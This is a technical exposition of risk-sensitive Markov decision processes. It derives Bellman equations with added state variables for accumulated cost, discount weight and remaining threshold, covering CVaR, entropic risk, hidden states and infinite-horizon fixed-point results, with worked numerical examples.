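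Choosing the best action at each step gives the Bellman equation for the inner problem,

J_N(x, s, t) = g(s + t·c_N(x)),

Jₙ(x, s, t) = min over a of E[ Jₙ₊₁(x′, s + t·c, βt) ],

where the expectation runs over the next state x′ and the cost c, given x and a. Unlike the ordinary equation, it has no immediate cost added to the next value and no factor β in front of it, because both now appear inside the arguments of Jₙ₊₁. For g(y) = y the solution is Jₙ(x, s, t) = s + t·Vₙ(x), where Vₙ is the value function of the ordinary equation. The terms s and t then have no effect on which action is best, and the agent is back at the original problem.

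### Backward induction on the two-cost example

In the two-cost example, the first cost is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second is a sure 6 or an even chance of 0 or 10, which discounting halves. Take g(y) = (y − 3)⁺, the excess over a threshold of 3. (How the agent arrives at 3 is a matter for the outer problem.) There is no terminal cost, so the value after the second cost is (s − 3)⁺. One step back, the agent can be in either of two extended states:

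| Extended state | Choice | Possible totals | Expected excess over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, 0, 1/2) | Safe | 3 | 0 |
| (x, 0, 1/2) | Risky | 0 or 5 | 1 |
| (x, 4, 1/2) | Safe | 7 | 4 |
| (x, 4, 1/2) | Risky | 4 or 9 | 3.5 |

The agent plays safe at (x, 0, 1/2), gambles at (x, 4, 1/2), and has values of 0 and 3.5 there. At the start, the value is their average,

J₀(x, 0, 1) = (0 + 3.5)/2 = 1.75.

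Applying the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to this gives the CVaR of 6.5 found earlier. The original state x is the same in all four rows, but the calculation gives different actions because s differs.

The Bellman equation also covers accumulated costs that never occur in the example. At t = 1/2, the safe choice has an expected excess of s. The risky choice has an expected excess of s/2 + 1 if s is at most 3, and s − 1/2 if s is larger. The agent should therefore make the safe choice if s is below 2 and the risky choice if s is above 2. When s is above 3, both choices are certain to end above the threshold, so only their means matter, and the risky choice is better by the difference in discounted means, 1/2.

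The best choice also depends on the discount weight. If the agent faced the same choice one period later, at t = 1/4, the safe action would add 1.5 to the total cost and the risky one would add 0 or 2.5. The agent would then switch to the gamble at s = 2.5. With an accumulated cost of 2.25, it gambles at t = 1/2, where the expected excess is 2.25 for the safe action and 2.125 for the risky one. At t = 1/4 it plays safe, because the expected excess is 0.75 for the safe action and 0.875 for the risky one.

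### When an optimal policy exists

With finitely many states and actions, the minimum in the Bellman equation is a minimum over a short list, and any actions that attain it form an optimal policy. An insurer that chooses an amount of cover, or a firm that chooses a quantity to produce, has a continuum of actions, and then a best action may fail to exist. Bäuerle and Glauner prove the result for this more general setting. They write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, which is independent from period to period, and the cost as a function of the current state, the action and the next state. (In the two-cost example the first cost is random although the next state is always the same. One can cover this case by letting the cost depend on the disturbance directly, and the proof stays the same as long as the agent observes the cost.)

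Their Theorem 4.4 states that the lowest achievable value after any history depends only on the current triple (x, s, t) and satisfies the Bellman equation. The assumptions ensure that some action attains the minimum at every triple, and any policy that always chooses such an action is optimal.

An agent that can choose any cost above 0, but not 0 itself, has no best action because a lower cost is always available. If the action set is compact, any sequence of ever better actions has a limit point in the set.

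The cost function must be **lower semicontinuous**, which means that it may jump, but its value at a jump must be no higher than the limits from nearby points. Suppose that driving at speed a, up to 100, costs 100 − a in lost time, plus a fine of 60 for speeds above 50. The best speed is exactly 50, at a cost of 50. If the fine also applied at 50, the driver could get arbitrarily close to a cost of 50 by driving slightly below 50, but could not reach it.

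The action sets must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that if actions are available in states that approach x, some limit of these actions must be available in x. Suppose the agent can move to any state y between 0 and 1 at a cost of 1 − y. The next period is free if y is below 1, but it costs 5 at y = 1 because the free action is missing there. The agent then does better the closer y is to 1, as long as y stays below 1, so no choice is optimal. The assumption rules this out because the free action would have to be available at 1 as well.

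**Continuous transitions.** For each value of the disturbance, a small change in the state or action must cause only a small change in the next state. Otherwise the same trouble could arise if an action sent the system to a bad state while all neighbouring actions sent it to good ones. Bäuerle and Glauner require only lower semicontinuity of the transitions when the state is a single number and a higher state means higher costs, a higher next state and no additional actions.

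**Costs bounded below.** The proof requires expectations to preserve lower semicontinuity, which Fatou's lemma guarantees for functions with a common lower bound. Without such a bound, this can fail. For example, a cost of −k with probability 1/k, and 0 otherwise, has an expectation of −1 for every k. As k grows, the probability of a nonzero cost goes to 0, so the limiting cost is 0 and the expectation jumps up from −1 to 0. Bäuerle and Glauner assume non-negative costs, which is equivalent, and require no upper bound. Some policies may have an infinite expected cost, provided that from every starting state at least one policy has a finite one.

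The proof assumes that g is increasing and convex, but it uses convexity only to conclude that g is continuous. It still holds if g has a jump, provided g takes the lower value there. For a finite horizon, the proof therefore also covers the inner problem for quantiles, in which g jumps from 0 to 1 just above the threshold.

### Why the rest of the history does not help

The theorem compares policies that use only the triple with policies that may use every past state, action and cost. Its proof works backwards. At time N no decision remains, and the value is g(s_N + t_N·c_N(x_N)) whatever else happened. Now suppose that from time n + 1 onwards, some policy based on the triple is optimal after every history, with value Jₙ₊₁. Write V(hₙ) for the lowest value that any policy achieves after the history hₙ. By the recursion for a fixed policy,

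V(hₙ) = inf over π of E[ V_π(hₙ₊₁) | hₙ ].

No policy can do better after time n + 1 than the best possible continuation, so

V(hₙ) ≥ inf over π of E[ V(hₙ₊₁) | hₙ ].

By the supposition, V(hₙ₊₁) equals Jₙ₊₁ at the new triple. The policy now enters the expression only through its current action a, and the right side becomes

min over a of E[ Jₙ₊₁(x′, sₙ + tₙc, βtₙ) ].

This minimum depends on the history only through xₙ, sₙ and tₙ. The assumptions ensure that some action attains it and that this action can be chosen as a measurable function of the triple, so the expectations remain well defined. The agent can take this action and then follow the policy that is optimal from time n + 1 onwards. The resulting policy is also based on the triple, and its value equals the lower bound. Since V(hₙ) is the lowest value over all policies, it cannot exceed this bound and must therefore equal it. The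 same reasoning applies at time n − 1, and the induction continues to time 0.

Randomising between actions does not help here either, because the expected value of a randomised action is an average of the actions' values and cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

Bäuerle and Ott had earlier reached the same conclusion for the CVaR problem by comparing three nested classes of policies. Policies in the smallest class depend only on the current extended state. The middle class contains all history-dependent policies of the original problem, and the largest contains all history-dependent policies of the extended problem. By a standard theorem on MDPs with expected cost, the smallest and largest classes have the same infimum, so the middle class must have it too. This argument does not require the continuity assumptions, because it holds whether or not any policy attains the infimum. Bäuerle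 and Ott add compactness and semicontinuity afterwards to prove that an optimal policy exists.

### The triple as a sufficient statistic

Bäuerle and Glauner conclude that (x, s, t) is a sufficient statistic for the original decision problem, a concept they take from Hinderer's *Foundations of Non-stationary Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time Parameter* (1970). In such a general problem, the available actions, probabilities and costs may all depend on the whole history. A summary of the history is sufficient if

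- the available actions depend on the history only through the summary;
- given the action, so do the probabilities of what the agent observes next;
- given the action, so do the costs;
- the agent can compute the new summary from the old one, its action and the new observation.

We can check the conditions for the inner problem by treating g(C) as a single cost that the agent incurs at the end. The original state x determines the available actions and the probabilities of the next state and cost, and the agent observes each new value of x directly. The state x fails only the condition on costs, because the final cost depends on all the earlier ones. Adding s and t to the state fixes this, because the final cost is then g(s + t·c_N(x)), and the transition rule updates both s and t from the latest cost.

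"Sufficient" here means that the triple suffices for each fixed g. Because g appears only in the terminal cost and not in the transition rule, the same triple works for agents with different attitudes to risk. This includes agents whose g is not increasing, such as the function x + λ(x − b)² from the mean-variance problem. The recursion still holds for such a g, and with finitely many states and actions it yields an optimal policy. With a continuum of actions, the existence proof no longer applies as it stands, because it relies on higher accumulated cost never being better.

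A smaller statistic than the triple is sometimes enough. An agent minimising expected cost needs neither s nor t. Without discounting, t is always 1, so the state doesn't need it. For CVaR, the remaining threshold (q − s)/t can replace both s and t.

The triple also doesn't determine which g the agent should use. At (x, 4, 1/2) the agent should gamble if its threshold is 3, but play safe if its threshold is 6. An agent minimising CVaR must therefore carry its threshold from the start, and the best threshold can depend on events that did not happen. Suppose the first cost in the example is 4 or 8 instead of 0 or 4. Every total rises by 4, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the best policy still plays safe after the lower first cost and gambles after the higher one. It now plays safe at (x, 4, 1/2), where it gambled before. In both versions the agent has incurred a cost of 4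 by this point and faces the same choice from then on. The only difference is the other possible first cost, which was 0 and is now 8, and this raises the best threshold from 3 to 7.

### Where the construction comes from

Kreps studied a much more general problem in *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* (1977). His agent has countably many states and finitely many actions, and maximises the expectation of an arbitrary utility function of the entire sequence of states. For such a general utility function, a short summary of the past may not suffice. In the companion paper, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps assumes stationary preferences and investigates when stationary and memoryless strategies are optimal. Bäuerle and Rieder credit the two papers with the idea of a variable for the accumulated cost, and with the "summary space" in which such variables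 take their values. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the discounted version to Bäuerle and Ott, and note that Kreps had outlined a similar statistic for the undiscounted case.

For a discounted sum of costs, the summary shrinks to one or two numbers. The later papers differ in the functions g and the costs that they allow:

| Work | Function g in the inner problem | Cost per period | Added variables |
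|---|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Ott (2011) | (y − q)⁺, for CVaR | Between 0 and a fixed bound | Remaining threshold |
| *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014) | Any continuous, strictly increasing function | Between two positive bounds | A variable each for accumulated cost and discount weight |
| Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) | Any increasing convex function, for spectral risk | Bounded below only | A variable each for accumulated cost and discount weight |

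Bäuerle and Rieder introduced the separate discount weight because the agent can rescale the threshold to the current period for (y − q)⁺, but not for a general g. For CVaR alone, Uğurlu allowed unbounded costs in 2017 but required them to have a finite expectation. Bäuerle and Glauner later dropped that requirement.

Bäuerle and Glauner's 2020 theorem is more general in some respects, but it leaves out concave functions, which Bäuerle and Rieder also treat. For a finite horizon this restriction is mild, since Bäuerle and Glauner's proof only needs g to be continuous.

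Ávila Pires and colleagues have since extended the idea by letting the stock have several components, so that an agent can track several kinds of reward at once. They also let the next state and the reward depend on the stock. For example, a process can stop when the stock reaches zero or grows too large, a rule that the original state alone could not express.

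## Which added variables are needed, and which can be dropped

The triple (x, s, t) works for every disutility function g, but for many of them the agent needs fewer variables. Dropping a variable saves a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve the Bellman equation for every combination of the variables' values. If it distinguishes 200 levels of accumulated cost, dropping s leaves 200 times fewer combinations.

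Recall that the total cost is s + tR, where R is the cost still to come in the money of the current period. At each step the agent ranks its actions by E[g(s + tR)]. Suppose that for some summary k of s and t,

g(s + tR) = A + B · h(R, k),

where A and B depend only on s and t, and B is positive. Adding A and multiplying by B do not change the ranking, so the agent can compare its actions knowing only k. It must also be able to compute the next k from the current one and the latest cost. If it can do both, k replaces s and t.

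### Linear and exponential functions

For g(y) = y, A is s, B is t, and nothing is left for k to record, so the agent needs neither variable.

The exponential function splits into exp(γs) · exp(γtR). As shown earlier, the fixed factor exp(γs) drops out, while t stays and scales the agent's risk aversion from γ to γt. Let Vₙ(x, t) be the lowest entropic risk of the remaining cost tR. Then

Vₙ(x, t) = min over a of (1/γ) · ln E[ exp(γ{t·c + Vₙ₊₁(x′, βt)}) ].

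Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the infinite-horizon version of this equation for rewards. Without discounting, the original state suffices.

They also work through an example from Jaquette (1976), which shows that t can matter when s does not. Stated in terms of costs, it is a prevention problem. Every second period the system is in state 1, and the agent may pay 1 for prevention. One period later it loses 8 with probability 0.5 if it paid and 0.9 if it did not. The system then returns to state 1. The discount factor is β = 1/2, and the agent minimises entropic risk with γ = 1.

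At the start of a round, the loss of 8 is worth 4. With prevention, the round costs 1 or 5 with equal probability, a mean of 3. Without it, the round costs 4 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, a mean of 3.6. Entropic risk adds up over independent costs, so the agent can decide each round separately:

| Round | Discount weight t | Entropic risk with prevention | Entropic risk without prevention |
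|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.195 | 0.228 |

The agent declines prevention in the first round and buys it in every later one. Prevention lowers the mean cost but raises the worst possible cost from 4 to 5, and in the first round the worst case matters more to an agent with γ = 1. As the discount weight t shrinks, the discounted costs shrink too and the mean matters more, so the agent switches to buying prevention once t falls below about 0.456. The accumulated cost after the first round is either 0 or 4, and the agent buys prevention in both cases.

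An agent that minimises expected cost would buy prevention in every round, but one that applies entropic risk recursively would never buy it. The recursive agent measures the risk of the loss before discounting, so it compares 4.65 with 3.95 in every round.

### The remaining threshold

In the inner problem for CVaR, g(y) = (y − q)⁺. Taking the factor t out of the bracket gives

(s + tR − q)⁺ = t · (R − (q − s)/t)⁺.

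The summary is the remaining threshold z = (q − s)/t, which is the amount that the agent can still spend before costs start to count, in the money of the current period. After a cost of c it becomes

z′ = (q − s − t·c)/(βt) = (z − c)/β.

The agent can compute this without knowing s, t or q. Bäuerle and Glauner attribute the saving to positive homogeneity: if one multiplies both the cost and the threshold by a positive number, the excess grows by the same factor. Let Wₙ(x, z) be the lowest expected excess over z from period n onwards. The Bellman equation for CVaR is then

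W_N(x, z) = (c_N(x) − z)⁺,

Wₙ(x, z) = min over a of β · E[ Wₙ₊₁(x′, (z − c)/β) ].

In the two-cost example with q = 3, the remaining threshold z is 3/(1/2) = 6 after a first cost of 0 and (3 − 4)/(1/2) = −2 after a first cost of 4. At z = 6, the safe cost of 6 gives an excess of 0 and the gamble between 0 and 10 gives an expected excess of 2, so the agent chooses the safe cost. At z = −2, the expected excess is 8 for the safe cost and 7 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. Halving these four excesses gives 0, 1, 4 and 3.5, the values found earlier with the triple.

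The agent's rule for this choice also becomes simpler. With the triple, the agent switched from the safe cost to the gamble at s = 2 when t was 1/2, and at s = 2.5 when t was 1/4. Both points correspond to a remaining threshold of z = 2, so the agent gambles whenever z is below 2.

The variable z includes the threshold, which the triple leaves out. At (x, 4, 1/2), the agent gambled when the best threshold was 3 and played safe when it was 7. The remaining threshold z is −2 in the first case and 6 in the second, which is enough to determine the agent's action. Because z starts at q, one solution of the Bellman equation covers every threshold, and the outer problem only has to compare starting values.

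If costs lie between 0 and M, only values of z between 0 and M/(1 − β) need attention. When z is below 0, every further unit of cost counts in full, so the agent minimises the expected cost. When z is above M/(1 − β), the remaining costs cannot reach the threshold, so all actions are equally good.

Other objectives allow the same step:

- For quantiles, the agent minimises the probability that the total exceeds q, which is the probability that R exceeds z. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) solves the undiscounted version by adding a single target variable, from which the agent subtracts each reward.
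- A weighted sum of the mean and CVaR leads to g(y) = ay + b(y − q)⁺. This becomes as + t · {aR + b(R − z)⁺}, and the term as drops out.
- For the mean plus λ times the variance, g is a squared distance to a target, and the agent needs only the remaining target.

### Stock, and when rescaling works

The stock used by Ávila Pires and colleagues is the same device. They add each reward to the stock and divide the sum by the discount factor β. If costs are entered as negative rewards and the stock starts at q, the update is (z − c)/β and the stock is the remaining threshold z. If costs are entered as positive numbers and the stock starts at −q, the stock is −z.

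Starting at 0 with positive costs gives the ratio s/t. This is the right variable for a power function, because

(s + tR)ᵖ = tᵖ · (s/t + R)ᵖ.

The ratio s/t can also replace the separate variables s and t when the utility is logarithmic, since log(s + tR) = log t + log(s/t + R). After a cost of c, the ratio becomes (s/t + c)/β.

In every version, the total, measured from the starting value of the stock, equals t · (stock + R). The agent ranks its actions by the distribution of stock + R, but its objective depends on the distribution of t · (stock + R). The two rankings agree if multiplying two random costs by the discount factor never reverses their order under the objective. Entropic risk can reverse it. In Jaquette's example, an agent that tracked only the stock would compare 4.33 with 3.90 in every round and never buy prevention.

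For CVaR, the threshold q has to go into the starting stock. The function (y)⁺ is indifferent to scaling, but (y − q)⁺ is not, because shrinking a cost changes where it lies relative to q. Rescaling can also fail if only part of a threshold stays in the function. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of maximising the probability that the return exceeds a target by a fixed margin. If the margin stays in the function, their method is guaranteed to work only with a finite horizon and no discounting.

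### Functions that need both variables

A spectral risk measure that mixes CVaRs at two levels generally has two thresholds. Take g(y) = (y − 3)⁺ + (y − 6)⁺ and the familiar choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10. Compare two situations in which the remaining threshold up to 3 is equal to 1:

- At s = 2.5 and t = 1/2, the safe total is 5.5, with a disutility of 2.5. The gamble leads to 2.5 or 7.5, with an expected disutility of 3. The agent plays safe.
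- At s = 2.75 and t = 1/4, the safe total is 4.25, with a disutility of 1.25. The gamble leads to 2.75 or 5.25, with an expected disutility of 1.125. The agent gambles.

In the second situation the gamble can no longer reach the upper threshold of 6. The agent could track both remaining thresholds instead of s and t, but those are also two numbers, and they determine s and t.

Even with discounting, the agent can drop t if its policy may depend on the date, since t = βⁿ in period n. Bäuerle and Glauner point out that one can also build the discounting into the costs by including the factor βⁿ in the cost function of period n, so that the date replaces t. Keeping track of the date adds no work in a finite-horizon problem, because the agent computes a separate rule for each date anyway. The ratios are more useful over an infinite horizon, where they let the agent drop the date as well.

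| Objective | g(s + tR), up to constant factors | Added variables | Added variables without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | s + tR | None | None |
| Entropic risk | exp(γs) · exp(γtR) | t | None |
| CVaR | t · (R − z)⁺ | z = (q − s)/t | q − s |
| Mean and CVaR combined | as + t · {aR + b(R − z)⁺} | z = (q − s)/t | q − s |
| Probability of exceeding q | 1 if R > z, otherwise 0 | z = (q − s)/t | q − s |
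| Mean plus variance, with target m | t² · (R − (m − s)/t)² | (m − s)/t | m − s |
| Power function | tᵖ · (s/t + R)ᵖ | s/t | s |
| Other functions, including those with several thresholds | Does not split | s and t | s |

### Hidden states

All of this assumes that the agent sees its costs. If the cost depends on a part of the state, y, that the agent cannot observe, the accumulated cost s is hidden too. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) shows that the agent then needs t, the observed part of the state x, and the joint distribution of y and s given everything it has observed.

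At the start, the agent has a prior distribution for y, and s is 0. After each step, it updates every pair (y, s) that is still possible. It adds t times the cost that y would have caused to s, and uses Bayes' rule to weight the pair by how likely y was to produce the new observation. It then spreads this weight over the possible next hidden states and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Separate distributions for y and s would not be enough, because they omit how the two are related. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent minimizes the expected excess of total cost over a threshold of 4. A hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability, and the agent has already incurred an unseen cost of 0 if it is good and 4 if it is bad. Action A costs 4 in good condition and nothing in bad, while action B always costs 1.5. A brings the total to exactly 4 either way, with no excess. B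 brings it to 1.5 or 5.5, an expected excess of 0.75, so the agent should choose A. If the agent had only the separate distributions and treated them as independent, it would calculate an expected excess of 1 for A and choose B.

Now suppose a coin toss unrelated to the condition decided the first cost. The separate distributions of y and s are the same as before, but action A can now lead to a total of 8, with probability 1/4. A's expected excess is 1, and the agent should pick B.

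Some of the earlier savings carry over. If the cost does not depend on the hidden state y, the agent knows s and needs only that number and an ordinary distribution over y. For an exponential function, the agent can replace the joint distribution with one over y alone, which weights each hidden state in proportion to its probability times the average of exp(γs) in that state. In the example above with γ = 1/4, the bad condition gets a weight of e and the good one a weight of 1, so the bad condition's adjusted probability is 0.73 instead of 0.5. Earlier work on the exponential case called this distribution the information state and derived it by a change of probability measure. Bäuerle and Rieder treat it as a special case of the general update. With a power function, the agent can rescale s by t but still needs a joint distribution.

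One application of the method is the sale of a house. The offers come from a distribution with an unknown parameter, and the cost of waiting for another offer depends on the same parameter. The seller accepts the first offer above a reservation level, which changes as the conditional distribution changes.

*Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2019) replaces the joint distribution over hidden states and costs with fewer variables when g is a weighted sum of exponentials and the problem has a finite horizon and finitely many states. Each exponential gets its own adjusted distribution over hidden states and its own running cost. With ten hidden states and three exponentials, this requires about 30 numbers, compared with 2,000 for a joint distribution with 200 cost levels. Such sums can also approximate many other functions. If the approximation error is at most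 ε over the possible totals, the policy that is best for the sum has an expected disutility within 2ε of the minimum.

### Random time between decisions

In a semi-Markov model, a machine may run for a month or for five years before the next decision is due, so the number of decisions so far no longer determines the discount weight. *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (Bhabak and Saha, 2021) therefore adds the elapsed time and the accumulated cost to the state.

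If costs arise at a constant rate r until the next decision, discounting is continuous at rate δ, and the stay in the current state lasts for a time u, the update is

s′ = s + t · r(1 − exp(−δu))/δ,  t′ = t · exp(−δu).

Here the discount weight t is exp(−δ · elapsed time), so either the weight or the elapsed time can be computed from the other. With δ = 0.1 per year, the weight after the first stay is 0.90 if the stay lasted one year and 0.61 if it lasted five. The rule is the same as before, except that a random discount factor exp(−δu) replaces β.

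Bhabak and Saha prove that with an exponential utility, the state does not need to include the accumulated cost but still needs the elapsed time. For CVaR, the remaining threshold still works when the time spent in each state is random, because any positive discount weight can be taken outside the positive part. After each stay, the agent subtracts the cost c from the threshold z and divides the result by the discount factor for the length of that stay.

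### Several cost streams

Laschos and colleagues also consider an agent with several kinds of cost, each with its own discount factor, and a disutility function that depends on all the totals. In general, the agent needs one accumulated cost and one discount weight for each kind.

Their example without discounting shows that the test for dropping variables applies to each cost stream separately. In each round, an investor divides one unit of wealth between two assets. With probability 1/2, it loses as much gold as it put into the first asset, and independently, with probability 1/2, it loses as much silver as it put into the second. The disutility of the total losses is gold² + μ · silver, with μ between 0 and 2. The optimal share for the first asset is μ/2 minus the gold lost so far, or 0 if that is negative. The investor can forget the silver lost so far because it enters the disutility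 linearly. With μ = 1, the investor splits its wealth equally until it first loses gold, in the amount of 1/2, and then puts everything into the second asset.

If the agent cares only about the sum of two cost streams, one accumulated cost s is enough, since the total is s + t₁R₁ + t₂R₂, where tᵢ is the current discount weight on stream i and Rᵢ is that stream's remaining cost. But if the discount factors differ, the agent needs to know the date as well as the remaining threshold, because dividing by t₁ leaves R₂ multiplied by t₂/t₁, which changes from period to period.

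### Other discount functions

Exponential discounting applies the same factor to a one-period delay at every date. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a cost in period n is dₙ = 1/(1 + kn). With k = 1, delaying a cost by one period multiplies its weight by 1/2 at the start and by 10/11 nine periods later, so the agent is less patient about the near future than about the distant future.

The date then matters even when g is linear. An agent with k = 1 that is choosing between a refund of 1 now and a refund of 1.1 one period later takes the 1, because the later refund is worth 0.55 now. If the agent faces the same choice in period 365, it waits, because the later refund is worth almost 1.10 in that period's money. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that no stationary policy can express such preferences.

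Moghimi and colleagues keep the stock but divide it at each step by the factor for that date, dₙ₊₁/dₙ, instead of a constant β. The policy may depend on the date. Before comparing two distributions of stock + R, the agent multiplies both by dₙ to convert them back to period-0 money. The objective therefore no longer has to be indifferent to scaling, and the method covers all optimized certainty equivalents, including entropic risk. They prove that backward induction finds an optimal policy if the horizon is finite and known and the objective is indifferent to mixtures. For CVaR, the agent needs both the remaining threshold and the date, because the date determines which factor to divide the threshold by.

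A small grid world shows how discounting and risk aversion interact. The agent starts in one corner of an 8-by-8 grid and can only move up or right. Six target cells lie on the diagonal, and reaching one ends the problem with a refund (a negative cost). The first target takes 2 moves to reach and each further one takes 2 more, so the agent can delay a refund only by choosing a farther target. For each target, the table gives the sure refund, in period-0 money, that the agent considers equally good. The best target in each row is in bold.

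| Objective | Discounting | Target 1: 40 or 0 | Target 2: 70 or 0 | Target 3: 40 or 10 | Target 4: 20 for certain | Target 5: 70 or 20 | Target 6: 40 or 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | β = 0.8 | 16.00 | **17.92** | 8.19 | 4.19 | 6.04 | 3.01 |
| Expected cost | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | **10.00** | 8.75 | 4.17 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.92 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | **4.65** | 4.19 | 4.00 | 2.96 |
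| Entropic, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.90 | 2.50 | **3.23** | 2.87 |
| Entropic, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 3.74 | **4.19** | 3.15 | 2.88 |
| Entropic, γ = 1.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.46 | **2.79** |

(Where a target has two refunds, they are equally likely.)

All six agents choose different targets. Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents a later one. The risk-neutral agent decides between the first two targets. The second has 64% of the first's weight with β = 0.8 but only 50% with hyperbolic discounting, so the agent no longer waits for it. The agent with γ = 0.5 decides between the third and fifth targets. The fifth has 41% of the third's weight with β = 0.8 but 60% with hyperbolic discounting, so this agent switches to the fifth.

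None of the agents in this grid needs an added variable. Nothing accumulates before the refund, and because every move goes up or right, an agent's position determines the time step.

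## Infinite horizons: fixed points, value iteration and stationary policies

Over a finite horizon, the date can replace the discount weight t. Over an infinite horizon, the agent would then need infinitely many rules, one for each date. With t in the state, the agent can use a single rule that maps (x, s, t) to an action in every period. Bäuerle and Glauner consider the infinite-horizon problem easier for this reason.

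Using one rule for all triples is only partly a simplification, because that rule can still prescribe different actions at different dates through t. But including t also replaces an infinite chain of equations with a single equation, and t tracks time by decreasing to zero. For CVaR the simplification is complete, because a rule based on the remaining threshold z = (q − s)/t does not need the date.

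### An equation without g

Suppose that the costs, the transitions and the available actions do not depend on the date, and that there is no terminal cost. Let J(x, s, t) be the lowest expected disutility when costs run on for ever. It satisfies

J(x, s, t) = min over a of E[ J(x′, s + t·c, βt) ].

In the finite-horizon problem, g entered through the value at the last period. The infinite-horizon problem has no last period, so g does not appear in the equation. The equation is therefore the same for every disutility function, so it must have many solutions.

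If J is a solution, so is J + 5, because adding 5 to J raises both sides by the same amount. Every constant function is also a solution, and it makes all actions look equally good. The function s + t·V(x), where V(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x, is another solution because it is the value function for g(y) = y. An agent that found this solution by mistake would behave as if it were risk-neutral. Each of the following theorems therefore adds a condition that picks out the right solution.

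### The smallest solution

Bäuerle and Glauner allow non-negative costs with no upper bound. They keep the compactness and continuity assumptions of the finite problem, and consider functions v(x, s, t) that are lower semicontinuous, increasing in s and t, and never below g(s). By their Theorem 5.1, J is the smallest solution among these functions. A stationary policy that picks a minimising action at every triple (x, s, t) is optimal.

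Value iteration finds J by starting from g(s) and repeatedly applying the right side of the equation. After N rounds it gives J_N, the lowest expected disutility if costs stop after N periods. Since costs are non-negative, a longer horizon never lowers the total, so the functions J_N rise towards a limit. If a solution v is at least g(s), applying the right side to both preserves their order. This leaves v unchanged and turns g into J₁, so v is at least J₁. Repeating the step shows that v is at least every J_N, and therefore at least their limit.

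The limit cannot exceed J, because stopping the costs early never increases their total. It could lie below J if the action sets were not compact. Suppose β = 1/2 and the agent chooses a whole number k at the start, then incurs a cost of 2ᵏ after k periods. The discounted cost is 1 for every k. But with a horizon of N periods, the agent can choose a number above N and incur no cost within the horizon. Every J_N is therefore g(0), while J is g(1).

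Compactness rules out such endless postponement. The best first actions for longer and longer horizons have a limit point, and by lower semicontinuity this action does as well as the limit of the J_N promises. The limit therefore solves the equation. An agent that follows the minimising rule has an expected disutility no higher than this limit after any number of periods, and so also over the infinite horizon. (Bäuerle and Glauner's written proof derives the first inequality twice and leaves out the reverse one, but their assumptions supply it in this way.)

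None of these steps uses β < 1, so the theorem also covers undiscounted problems in which the system eventually reaches a state with no further costs, provided that some policy has a finite expected total cost from every starting state.

### A unique solution between two bounds

With discounting and bounded costs, the right solution is easier to recognise. If every cost lies between c₀ and C̄, the cost still to come lies between c₀/(1 − β) and C̄/(1 − β). In terms of costs, Theorem 3 in the survey by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz states that exactly one solution lies between

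g(s + t·c₀/(1 − β)) and g(s + t·C̄/(1 − β)).

As t shrinks to 0, both bounds approach g(s), so the terminal condition of the finite problem becomes a condition at t = 0. J + 5 does not satisfy this condition, because it approaches g(s) + 5.

Only one solution lies between the two bounds. Applying the equation n times expresses a solution at weight t through its values at weight βⁿt, where the bounds almost coincide for large n. Any two solutions between the bounds must therefore almost agree at βⁿt, and taking expectations and minima to compute their values at t cannot enlarge the difference.

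The agent can also improve a policy directly, starting with any stationary rule on the extended state. It computes the rule's value, then switches to the actions that minimise the expected next value. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Bäuerle and Rieder proved that this procedure also converges.

### The contraction for CVaR

For CVaR, let W(x, z) be the lowest expected excess of the remaining cost over the remaining threshold z. Over an infinite horizon it satisfies

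W(x, z) = min over a of β · E[ W(x′, (z − c)/β) ].

The factor β appears because W measures the excess in current-period money. If two functions differ by at most 1 everywhere, they differ by at most β after one application of the right side. This shrinking makes the right side a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point in a suitable complete class of functions, and iteration from any function in that class converges to it. The right side of the equation for the triple is not a contraction, because J and J + 5 stay 5 apart however many times it is applied.

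The constant 5 is no longer a problem here, since it becomes 5β after one step. But the equation still has several solutions:

- W itself, and also 2W;
- the zero function;
- V(x) − z, whose minimising actions are those of a risk-neutral agent. Inserting it on the right gives the minimum of E[c + βV(x′)] − z, which is V(x) − z again.

Bäuerle and Ott exclude the wrong solutions by considering only functions that are non-negative, never increase in z, and change by at most the change in z. These functions must also have the form f(x) − z for z below 0 and be zero once z reaches C̄/(1 − β). This rules out the zero function and 2W, which have the wrong slope below 0, and V(x) − z, which becomes negative for large z. By Theorem 4.2, the right side of the equation maps this class into itself and contracts distances by the factor β. By Theorem 4.3, W is the only solution in the class, and a stationary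 policy of minimising actions is optimal for the inner problem.

Muni and colleagues examined what happens outside this class. The operation is also a contraction on bounded functions, but its only fixed point there is zero. The true W is unbounded (for example, the excess at z = −1,000 is at least 1,000), so iteration from a bounded starting function converges to the wrong answer. Suppose iteration starts from the correct function, (−z)⁺, but with its values capped at 100. With β = 0.9, the values after n rounds are at most 100 · 0.9ⁿ. After 88 rounds they are below 0.01 everywhere, although the true value at z = −1 is at least 1.

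Muni and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the part that grows without limit. In terms of costs, the difference U(x, z) = W(x, z) − (−z)⁺ is the additional excess that future costs cause, and it lies between 0 and C̄/(1 − β). Its equation is

U(x, z) = min over a of E[ (c − z)⁺ − (−z)⁺ + β · U(x′, (z − c)/β) ].

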